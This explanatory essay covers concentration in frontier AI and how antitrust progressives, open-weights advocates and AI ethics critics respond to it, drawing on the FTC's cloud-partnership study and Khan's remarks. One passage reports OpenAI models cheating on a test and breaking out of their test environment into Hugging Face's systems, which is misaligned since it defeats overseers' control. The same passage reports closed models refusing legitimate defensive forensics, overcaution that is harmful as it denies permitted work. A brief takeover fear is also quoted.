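# Antitrust Progressives, Open-Weights Advocates and AI Ethics Critics Against Concentration in Frontier AI

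## The three groups and the market they object to

A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier AI. Three groups that agree on little else object to so few companies controlling the technology. Antitrust progressives want competition law to restrain private power. Open-weights advocates want capable models that anyone can download. AI ethics critics study the harm AI does now, such as to workers or privacy, and the corporate power behind it. Each group has to decide what to think of safety proposals that would also strengthen the largest developers.

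In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published one such proposal, an essay urging frontier developers to slow down together. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on holding back output, so Amodei asked the US government to mediate the cooperation or at least permit it, with waivers if necessary. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed the essay. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". She also noted experts who saw no reason to change the law, since existing guidance already lets companies share some safety information.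 Her link for that view appears to lead to the account of Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. A Chinese commentary, 锦缎's *我们需要警惕一种情形* (2026), defended open models, which its writer expected a slowdown to stifle.

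### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The weights start out random. During training, the program predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Training requires enormous amounts of compute, meaning chips and the data centers that house them, whereas copying the finished weights requires some disk space. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, train it further on private data, or train away the refusals that its developer built in.

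An open-weight model is one whose developer has made its weights public, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. A closed model stays on its owner's machines, and users reach it only through the owner's service. The owner sets the price, can watch for misuse, and can turn customers away. Much of the argument over openness is about this control over access, which lets an owner cut off rivals as well as criminals. Publishing a model's weights permanently removes the developer's power to do either.

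People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term fits badly. Anyone with a program's source code can read how it works, change a line and rebuild it. Weights are closer to the finished product. Nobody can tell why a model behaves as it does by reading through its billions of numbers, and rebuilding it from scratch requires compute as well as the training data and training code, which many developers keep to themselves. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, told start-up founders that the software definition does not carry over neatly to AI, so the FTC would use the term "open-weights models" and mean only that the weights are public (*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, 2024).

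Khan's narrower term doesn't specify the license, so a developer can publish weights on terms that bar others from using them to compete with it. Khan also described firms that start open to attract developers and then close once those developers depend on them. The FTC had accused Meta of roughly this in an earlier market, where Facebook let outside developers build apps on its platform and later, according to the agency, restricted those that threatened it. Published weights are harder to withdraw than platform access because existing copies keep working, but a developer can still close the next version.

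### Four layers of one industry

The models are only one part of the business. Economists and regulators usually divide it into layers. In this table, each layer buys from the one above it.

| Layer | What it supplies | Main firms in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia, far ahead; AMD; Google and Amazon with their own designs; Huawei in China; TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips that the American firms design |
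| Cloud | Data-center capacity for rent | Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Oracle and CoreWeave behind them; Alibaba in China |
| Models | The trained systems themselves | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta in the US; Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China; Mistral in France |
| Applications | Products that people and businesses use | OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google, Microsoft and Anthropic; many smaller firms such as Perplexity and Cursor |

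Several companies operate in more than one layer, and Google operates in all four. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article by 吕 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Microsoft rents out data centers, sells applications and is OpenAI's largest shareholder. Nvidia is moving from chips into models. 吕 reports that in March 2026 Nvidia announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and what surrounds them. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and rent computing capacity to it.

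Concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, has to be measured layer by layer, and even then a count of firms can mislead. Two developers may compete hard for customers while renting from the same cloud company, or while that company owns part of one of them. In 2024, Khan worried that a firm that controlled the inputs could use that control to shut out competitors further down the supply chain. Her main example was Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors rely on. The FTC sued to stop the deal. Under Khan, the agency also opened an inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers.

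The layers also explain some alliances that would otherwise look odd. A free model competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, but whoever runs it still needs chips. 吕 argues that this is why Nvidia gains when open weights are plentiful.

### Who the groups are

Antitrust progressives, also called neo-Brandeisians, include Khan, other former officials of the Biden-era agencies, and research groups such as the Open Markets Institute. They fear that the firms that dominate search, social media and cloud computing will extend that dominance to AI, partly through deals that escape merger review. The Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal wrote to the antitrust agencies in 2026 about one such deal, the "reverse acquihire", in which a large firm hires a start-up's key people and often licenses its technology without buying the company. Antitrust progressives want existing law enforced, and they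 want government rather than companies to set the rules. When AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House that fall, Khan called self-regulation by big tech "a proven failure" and asked Congress to legislate, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

Open-weights advocates are a more mixed group, ranging from nonprofits such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation to venture investors, start-ups and some of the largest corporations in the world. Twenty-five companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a joint letter on July 24, 2026, and it had more than 270 signers by August 3, according to Scott's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026). The signers fear dependence on a few closed providers and the concentration of AI's economic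 gains in a few hands. They want lawmakers to hold off on restricting open weights. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they also conceded "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace. OpenAI, which mainly sells closed models, was not among the first signers but joined soon afterwards.

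AI ethics critics are mostly scholars, campaigners and writers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and the AI Now Institute are among the best known. They fear what AI companies are already doing, from surveillance to worsening conditions at work, and many of them suspect that talk of future catastrophe distracts from it. They want public and democratic control over whether and where AI gets used, a larger demand than more competition. Scott's essay shows how far this sets them apart from the open-weights camp. He compared the July letter with another from the same week, in which employees of frontier developers asked for government support for an international slowdown. He concluded that both would lead to AI spreading through every institution while a small circle of companies helped to write the rules for the most advanced systems.

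### Two views of what antitrust is for

Antitrust progressives are also called neo-Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939 who thought that very large companies endangered self-government whether or not they overcharged anyone. American courts moved away from that view in the 1970s. Under the consumer-welfare standard, which the legal scholar Robert Bork did most to popularize, courts ask whether a merger or practice is likely to harm buyers by raising prices or reducing output, quality or innovation. If such harm is unlikely, the firm's size alone does not violate the law.

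The standard gives judges a question they can answer with evidence, and it lets firms grow by being better without fearing a lawsuit. Defenders add that a looser test would protect weak competitors at their customers' expense. Khan made her name by arguing against the standard in a 2017 law review article on Amazon. She argued that low prices had hidden the company's growing power over the merchants who had to sell through it, and that a test built around price would detect the damage only after the competitors were gone.

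The difference shows in AI. Suppose a cloud company gives a promising developer cheap computing capacity in return for a stake and a promise to rent nowhere else. Users get a better model at a lower price, at least for now, and a court that follows Bork may well see nothing wrong. A Brandeisian sees that a possible challenger has become dependent on the cloud company. The price of using a model of any given ability has also fallen steeply, which looks like healthy competition to a follower of Bork but does little to settle a Brandeisian's concerns.

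In practice, the progressives use both vocabularies. In her 2024 talk, Khan spoke repeatedly of innovation, choice and lower costs, all of which Bork's followers would count. She also spoke of start-ups freed from the "arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", which is a complaint about power. Warren and her colleagues likewise objected that reverse acquihires consolidate the industry, and added that this could raise prices.

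The two schools are closer on an agreed slowdown, in which frontier developers would jointly limit the pace of AI development. An agreement among rivals to produce less is the standard example of harm under the consumer-welfare test too, and some legal experts whom Yildirim cites think a coordinated pause could count as such an agreement. This probably helps explain why suspicion of the 2026 request extended beyond the left. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's Republican chair, also told an audience to be "deeply suspicious" of the request.

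### Safety proposals that could favor large developers

Critics of AI safety rules often allege regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug ever reaches the market. Such rules can entrench the leading companies even when proposed sincerely, and can still make people safer when proposed out of self-interest. Four kinds of proposal recur, and each can entrench the leaders in a different way.

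- Licenses: a newcomer spends its funding while it waits for approval, and an established firm goes on selling the models it already has.
- Testing duties: the cost of an audit is much the same for any capable model, so it weighs most on the developer with the least revenue.
- Limits on releasing weights: businesses lose the free alternative to a closed model, and with it their leverage over the price.
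- Permission for rivals to coordinate: the leaders could settle the pace and the safety standards among themselves, and everyone else might then have to follow.

The first two often come together. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for the government to have the power to block those that fail. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that any such agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driver's licenses. Khan's position is harder to classify. Her precedents for governing a risky technology included pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, two industries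 in which selling a drug or running a reactor requires the government's approval.

How much a testing requirement favors large developers depends on who has to comply. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer with $10 billion and half from one with $20 million. Lawmakers can exempt smaller firms, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that OpenAI supports, would require outside audits of only the top developers. 锦缎 is not persuaded by such limits and expects that only the two to five richest labs will be able to afford frontier regulation. An exemption protects small firms while they stay small, but it may not protect a firm that is about to catch up with the leaders and crosses the threshold before it has comparable revenue.

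Thresholds help less with open weights. If a rule requires developers to monitor how people use their models, or to withdraw a model that proves dangerous, a closed developer can comply at some expense, but one that has published its weights cannot comply at all. Such a rule could prevent open release above the threshold without explicitly banning it.

Permission to coordinate differs from the rest because on its own it could weaken the leaders. If three companies agree to slow down and a fourth does not, the fourth gains on them. Coordination makes the leaders' position safer only if something else, such as a licensing rule or a limit on chips, also holds back their rivals. Ferguson objected specifically to companies asking for both an exemption and regulations that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge".

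## The antitrust progressives' case

Antitrust progressives think that dependence on competitors already holds back the leading developers' rivals, with or without a new safety rule. To train a frontier model, a company needs chips, data centers, data and experienced engineers, and it depends for much of this on firms building their own models. Those firms can beat it by making a better product, but they also have easier options, such as charging it more, serving it last or hiring away its founders.

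The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) examine the industry layer by layer in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They cite estimates that Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. TSMC manufactured those chips using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply, at up to $200 million each. The cloud market is nearly as concentrated. The Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) puts the combined share of Google, Amazon and Microsoft at two-thirds of the world market.

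This argument depends less on market shares than on the fact that the suppliers compete with their customers. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a 2023 report that Nvidia preferred not to give large allocations of scarce chips to companies trying to compete with it. A cloud provider can see which of its tenants' products succeed and then offer its own version. Investors know this and talk of a "kill zone" around dominant platforms, where they won't fund a start-up because the platform would probably crush it. On this account, much of the harm consists of companies that nobody founded, so the harm is hard to measure and the claim is hard to refute.

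Khan extended the argument to people and data in a July 2024 talk at Y Combinator, a San Francisco program that funds and advises start-ups. Founders had told the FTC that they could raise money but not hire, because noncompete clauses tied the best engineers to the dominant firms. The agency had banned such clauses that spring, but a federal court in Texas struck down the ban a month after her talk. A large company can also quietly rewrite its terms of service so that it may train on data its existing users have already provided, and a new company has no such users. "If one of the giants wants you to succeed, you just might," Khan said, summing up what founders had told her about needing an incumbent's favor.

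### What the FTC found in the cloud partnerships

The best evidence on how incumbents use their control of computing comes from the FTC's inquiry into three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand internal documents from companies even when it isn't investigating a violation. In January 2024 it sent orders under this section to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff published its findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), days before Khan's time as chair ended. The report starts with dollar amounts that the companies and the press had already made public.

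| Partnership | Reported investment | Cloud spending the developer promised in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The staff called this circular spending, in which the cloud company invests in the developer and the developer pays much of the money back to rent computing power. Google's partner promised to pay Google more than Google had invested. One cloud company wrote internally that if its partner ran out of money, the cloud company could rent the new hardware to others or use it itself. A venture fund that invested the same amount would have no hardware to reuse or rent out, so a cloud company can take bigger risks on a developer than almost anyone else can.

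The cost of training helps explain why developers accepted these partnerships. Amodei said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and he expected models to cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The partnerships gave developers discounted computing, engineering support and access to business customers. In return, the cloud companies got equity, a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own before it was available on its partner's cloud, or offer a substantially better model directly to customers than the one available there.

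The cloud companies also learned a great deal from their AI partners. One received weekly revenue trends and customer updates. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and at least one saw the partnership as a stopgap until its own model was competitive. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said publicly in 2023 that Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow.

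The study contains less evidence about companies outside the partnerships. In a summary on its website, the FTC quotes an employee of one cloud company complaining that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, which encouraged hoarding. The full report adds that at least one of the five companies expected only a few players to surpass the best models of the day, and saw such partnerships as an important way for a developer to stay ahead. Both remarks fit the progressives' account, but neither shows a cloud company refusing to serve a start-up in order to protect its partner.

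The staff wrote that they had made no formal legal or economic analysis and no judgment on whether anyone had broken the law. They had gathered no documents from competing developers and couldn't tell whether the partners' discounts were larger than those that other big customers negotiated in private. The study therefore establishes that the cloud companies had the means and some motive to favor their partners, but leaves open whether they did so at anyone's expense. In her statement on its release, Khan described only what such partnerships "can" do, such as create lock-in or deprive start-ups of inputs. Britain's competition authority had opened inquiries into both Anthropic partnerships in 2024 and closed them.

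These deals also complicate the progressives' case because they paid for much of the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that now compete with Google at the frontier. Not every restriction lasted, either. OpenAI used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider at the time of the study, but has since signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. A progressive would answer that the newcomers could succeed only by giving the incumbents a share of their success, and that Oracle and Amazon are large firms themselves.

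Some of the concern crossed party lines. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who would soon become chair, supported the report only in part in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), which his colleague Melissa Holyoak joined. But the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, read the Republicans' statements as a sign that the new administration would also pursue the largest technology companies.

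### Power without a price increase

Narechania and Sitaraman give several reasons why the Brandeisian worry about self-government applies to AI even if the cloud companies never overcharge anyone. If most of what people read and ask passes through a handful of models, the owners of those models can influence which subjects come up and how. Large companies also lobby on taxes and labor law as well as on their own products. And a concentrated industry makes a few individuals extremely rich, which gives them political influence too. Narechania and Sitaraman cite political science research finding that when the wealthy and the majority disagree, policy usually follows the wealthy.

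The Open Markets Institute prefers to argue from specific cases. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks in 2010 under pressure from Senator Joseph Lieberman, and it suspended Parler, a social network popular on the right, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Google and Amazon both blocked domain fronting, a technique the messaging app Signal had used to disguise its traffic from censors in Egypt, Iran and elsewhere. Many people would defend at least one of these decisions. The institute objects that a private company could make them all with little to restrain it, and that customers in a concentrated market have few other places to go. Parler did find another host, though it took about a month.

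Concentration can also spread one company's mistake to everyone. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine hospitals across the country relying on the same flawed medical model, so that the same plausible misdiagnosis turns up everywhere at once. They suspect that market structure also partly explains some of the bias and loss of privacy that people blame on AI, because a company without serious competitors has less reason to fix a biased product. They don't promise that competition would cure these problems, but this argument gives them some common ground with AI ethics critics and means they don't see competition and safety as naturally opposed.

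### Khan's case for open weights

If incumbents control the inputs, a model that anyone can download looks like a way around them. Khan's talk was mainly about this possibility. She began with Linux, the free operating system that volunteers and companies have built together for more than 30 years and that now runs the New York Stock Exchange. She said some of Y Combinator's own successes might never have existed without open-source software. Almost no start-up can afford to train a frontier model, but with published weights a founder can start from a model that somebody else paid to train and spend the money on a product. Investors can then back ten new applications instead of one more attempt at the underlying model.

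She then turned to dependence. A start-up that builds on a closed model pays the owner for each request through an API, and may have designed its whole product around that model by the time the price goes up. If it downloads a model's weights instead, it keeps that version and can move to a cheaper host or run the model on its own machines. A decent free model should also help start-ups that never use it, because it gives them leverage over price.

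The first two of Khan's three warnings concerned firms that open early and close later, and restrictive licenses. On the first, she mentioned Meta and also Google, which the Justice Department had accused of something similar. If a firm stopped releasing its weights, the old ones might soon not be good enough, which would weaken her argument about dependence. She gave no example of a restrictive license, but two days earlier Meta had released Llama 3.1 under a license that required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

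The third was criminal misuse. People were using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of others, including children, without their consent. "We are seeing this happen right now," she said. A consumer protection agency sees these harms every day. She didn't mention biological weapons or an AI system escaping control, and she didn't propose any limit on releasing weights. She asked her audience to be clear-eyed about the risks while embracing openness, but she didn't say what she would do about a model whose misuse could kill large numbers of people.

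Her talk built on "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", a post that the FTC's technology staff had published two weeks before, on July 10. According to the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open models, the post concluded that such models had "the potential to drive innovation, reduce costs, increase consumer choice". TechFreedom, a libertarian group and a less likely supporter, also praised it. Speaking for the group in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*, Jung welcomed the staff's observation that some of these models run on people's own devices, which is better for privacy. TechFreedom's *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024) argued that the FTC's existing powers against unfair and deceptive practices were a better way to handle the risks than SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises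 the president on telecommunications, was more guarded. Its *Competition, Innovation, Research*, published that July, called the effect of open weights on competition uncertain.

The post disappeared from the FTC's website in September 2025. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*, citing Wired, reports that the agency had removed two other Khan-era posts, both about harm to consumers, in August and more than 300 posts in March. The agency gave no explanation, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*, and someone at the FTC told Wired that the deletions raised serious concerns under federal records law. Under President Biden, the agency had kept old guidance it disagreed with and added a warning label.

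The new leadership was probably clearing out Khan's record when it deleted the post, without much concern for whether it agreed with a particular page. The deletion should not be read as a turn against open weights, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published a couple of months earlier, had encouraged companies to release them, in language that Gizmodo thought echoed the FTC's own. The staff's argument also remains in the 2025 partnership study, which quotes the post and notes that none of the five companies had published the weights of its flagship model.

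### The "false promise" of open source

Narechania and Sitaraman agree with most of Khan's account of the problem, but they expect much less from open-weights models than she does. They title one part of their article "The False Promise of Open-Source AI Competition", using "open-source" for much of what Khan calls "open-weights".

Their main objection is that a free model does not change who owns the chips and data centers. A start-up that downloads a free model and runs it on servers rented from Amazon no longer depends on OpenAI, but it does depend on Amazon, which sells competing models from the same data centers and can bundle them with other services or make them easier to use. Amazon did something similar in 2019 when it launched DocumentDB, a database service modeled on the open-source MongoDB. In the professors' view, this turned the work of open-source developers into a competitor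 to them.

They also read the history of open source differently from Khan, who pointed to Linux as a triumph. They point out that Linux has never seriously challenged Windows on personal computers, where its share had only just passed 4 percent. The open-source browser Firefox pioneered features that Google, Apple and Microsoft then built into their own browsers, and it now trails all three. Both readings of Linux are correct, because it succeeded on servers, where engineers choose the software, but failed on desktops, where people mostly use what comes with the machine. If AI follows the same pattern, open models may do well inside companies but make little difference to which assistant most people use.

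Openness can even be a way to stay dominant. Google gave away Android, and so many developers wrote apps for it that Google and Apple ended up with the only two major phone systems. Meta released PyTorch, which most academic researchers use to build models, and can now easily incorporate their work. This goes further than Khan's first warning, which was about companies that attract developers and then close. Google and Meta profited while these products stayed open.

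The stated disagreement is modest. The professors say only that open models won't completely solve the problem, and Khan called openness "just one way" to level the field. But the difference affects how each side would judge a safety rule that restricts the release of weights. People who see open models as the main check on the incumbents would consider such a rule a serious loss, while people who think the real power lies in chips and cloud could accept it more easily, provided the government also addressed those. The Open Markets Institute is somewhere in between. It calls open-source AI a potential "vital check" on big tech and wants the government to fund it, but it means models that are fully transparent about their training data as well as their weights, which many open-weight models are not.

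### Rules for a supplier that everyone needs

Antitrust progressives want more antitrust enforcement, but Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that it will be enough. Cases take years, and the Supreme Court has made some of the most relevant ones hard to win. A company that accuses a competitor of selling below cost to drive it out must show that the competitor could later recover its losses. When rival internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for its lines while selling its own service cheaply to the public, the Court held that AT&T had no duty to deal with them at wholesale and so no obligation to offer them fair terms. A cloud company that charged a competing model developer more than its own research team could make much the same defense. Narechania and Sitaraman also worry that if the government waits until it fully understands an industry, the industry may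 by then be powerful enough to block regulation.

They turn instead to the older law of railroads, telephone networks and utilities, which sets rules in advance for companies that others can't do without. Its bluntest tool is to separate a company's businesses. The Hepburn Act of 1906 generally prohibited railroads from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake, so that they had no reason to favor one shipper over another. A similar rule for AI would stop a company that rents out data centers from also selling models or applications, so Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini.

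Such a rule is easy to enforce because the only question is whether a company is in the forbidden business. But it also gives up any benefits of integration. Participants in at least one partnership the FTC studied thought that designing chips with a model developer had given the cloud company more performance for its money. Because integration may have such benefits, Narechania and Sitaraman do not yet propose separating chips from cloud.

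The milder alternative is a duty not to discriminate. The cloud company could keep building models, but it would have to publish its prices and offer outsiders the same terms as its own teams. This keeps the benefits of integration but is much harder to police. A regulator would have to check how long everyone waited for chips and whether they got the same quality of service, and the customers best placed to complain would be afraid of offending their supplier. The professors would add rules that make it easier to switch providers, including a common API.

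They also want a public option, in which the government would offer computing at a set price to researchers and small companies. This would give those users an alternative to private clouds and put some pressure on private prices. The US has planned something close to this, the National AI Research Resource, but its designers left room for it to buy capacity from commercial clouds. If it did, public money meant to provide an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft would go to those companies. NTIA observed in 2024 that funding for the resource was far less than the $7 billion Meta expected to spend on graphics chips that year. A public cloud that small could help universities a good deal, but it could not train a frontier model, so it would do little to reduce the incumbents' dominance in that part of the market.

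The Open Markets Institute combines most of these ideas with a more aggressive use of existing law. It would regulate the cloud as a public utility, block mergers and partnerships that reduce competition, and force dominant companies to sell business lines that create serious conflicts of interest, including cloud. In some cases where a company has misused people's data, it would make the company delete both the data and the resulting algorithms, reasoning that a fine would leave the competitive advantage in place. It also wants AI companies to get consent before they train on the work of writers and artists. That requirement could increase concentration, because the largest companies can best afford licenses.

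By 2026 the focus had moved from the cloud to the models themselves. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, argue that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now supply something as essential as a telephone line. Wheeler used to run the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone service. Nine in ten companies in Y Combinator's summer 2025 group were built around AI from the start, and nearly all of those depended on these three suppliers, each of which also sells its own applications.

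Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up that made a popular coding tool. In mid-2025 Anthropic, which sells its own coding tool, cut off Windsurf's access to its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was about to join a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler would prohibit this. Under their proposal, a model provider could not unjustly discriminate on price, speed or quality, drop a customer for competing with it, or use customers' data to copy their products.

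Windsurf is a single, unusual case, since few start-ups are about to be bought by their supplier's largest competitor. But it shows that at least one developer has used the power Khan described, and did so for openly commercial reasons. Cases in which a developer cites safety would be harder to judge. A rule against *unjust* discrimination presumably lets a developer turn away customers who might misuse a model. Somebody would still have to decide whether a particular refusal was about danger or competition, and Ramzanali and Wheeler don't discuss how.

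Narechania and Sitaraman see a use for the concentration they otherwise oppose. If every user of powerful AI has to go through a few cloud companies or model developers, a government worried about misuse can regulate access there. It could make the companies liable for what their customers do, so that they screen those customers, or it could license the users. The professors concede in a footnote that this might raise barriers to entry. It would also give incumbents a legal reason to refuse service, so any duty not to discriminate would have to cover the screening.

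## The open-weights advocates' case

Narechania and Sitaraman's idea of screening users at a few cloud companies or model developers works only if people can't get a capable model anywhere else. Open-weights advocates want to make sure people can get one elsewhere. Some mainly want protection from dominant companies and others from the government, and many also want cheaper models.

### Builders, libertarians and investors

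The builders of shared software have made this case the longest. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* describes a future in which people rent intelligence from a few companies and "the landlord can change the terms anytime". The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) draws on the group's experience with security: "Transparency has repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity." Hugging Face (2026), which runs a widely used website for sharing models, reports that about half of all downloads there are of models from individuals or from groups with no clear home country. Many of those models are probably adaptations of ones that large companies trained.

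Researchers have a more immediate need for open weights, because they can't take apart a model they can only reach through its owner's service. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, complains that publishing research, which gave the world the design behind today's language models, is "increasingly neglected by American companies". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, said that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

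Libertarians reached the same position through distrust of the state. Jung, of TechFreedom, objected that California's SB 1047 would "impose severe punishment on even well-meaning entrepreneurs" when other people misused their models. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and expensive modifications of them, so it would have reached few entrepreneurs directly. In May 2026 the Cato Institute attacked a White House plan for approving advanced models before release. ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026) summarizes Cato's fears, which included censorship and regulatory capture. A month later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* concluded that the government had found a "kill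 switch".

Investors and start-ups talk more about markets. Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, where Khan gave her talk. In *Why YC went to DC*, Tan (2024) warned that policy closing off AI development "would put more power in fewer hands". He also wanted forceful antitrust remedies and an end to noncompete clauses, positions close to Khan's and some way from the libertarians'. At the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, summed up their legal program as "Regulate harmful use, not open source development." But they also want the government to pay for research and shared computing and to consider open models when it buys AI.

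### How open weights might limit power

A supplier has trouble overcharging customers who can leave. Khan applied this point to start-ups, and the advocates apply it to ministries, hospitals and large companies as well. Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), an open letter with European allies, argues that governments that can host a model wherever they like won't get locked in to one vendor. Replit, which sells coding tools built on other companies' models, sees a benefit even in models it might not choose. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), its president, Michele Catasta, says Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

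Ramaswamy and Perault cite research estimating that a switch from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent and saved users $25 billion. Mozilla's essay suggests why so many customers stayed with closed models despite such large estimated savings. A developer can have a prototype running in minutes with a closed model, but an open one requires assembling separate tools for hosting, testing and safeguards. The writer admits to choosing the closed route on late-night projects. So a free model is a practical alternative mainly for customers who have engineers to run it or a host that will do the work for them.

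Outsiders who hold a model's weights can also test it without the owner's permission, examine its internal activity, retrain it to fix a fault, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Ramaswamy and Perault quote a maxim from open-source software, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The comparison is only partly right, since weights aren't readable like code and repairs spread differently. A fix to Linux goes into a new version that most users eventually install, but when a researcher retrains an open model to remove a fault, the faulty copies keep circulating, and anyone can retrain the repaired one to bring the fault back.

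Advocates also argue that one failure shouldn't disable everyone, and the June shutdown illustrates the point. Customers around the world lost Fable 5 because of one government's decision, while a company running a downloaded model on its own machines would have been unaffected. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, wrote that the suspension of Mythos had unnerved governments and companies, and he urged Canada, the EU and other "middle powers" to build on open-source AI instead.

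In July, OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 logged events. It first tried closed models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a team studying attack code from a criminal writing it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". It recounts how the team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days.

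This is probably the advocates' best piece of evidence, because an open-weights model solved a real problem that closed models had refused to help with. But Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on closed models. A closed developer could also give vetted security teams a version that refuses less, although a team that hadn't applied before an attack would still face refusals.

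Open models can also fail together. Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80 percent of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, and that Alibaba's Qwen models alone have passed 700 million downloads. A hidden flaw in such a popular family would end up in many products, and nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

Advocates also make a more basic political argument, that many people should be able to use powerful AI without asking permission. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, compares weights to steel and would leave them unregulated. "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. He compares a company that sells access to a model to an engine supplier. The government can hold such a company to standards, he argues, because it has terms of service and can watch for abuse. He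 compares applications to cars, and says laws on matters such as hiring and medicine already cover them.

That works well for a hiring tool that discriminates, since the employer is easy to find and sue. It works less well for someone who downloads a model to attack a power grid. Governments do control some materials, such as explosives and enriched uranium, before anyone builds anything with them. Downloading a model also doesn't make everyone equally powerful. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte each, so most users will rent it from a company with a data center.

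### "Bans in disguise"

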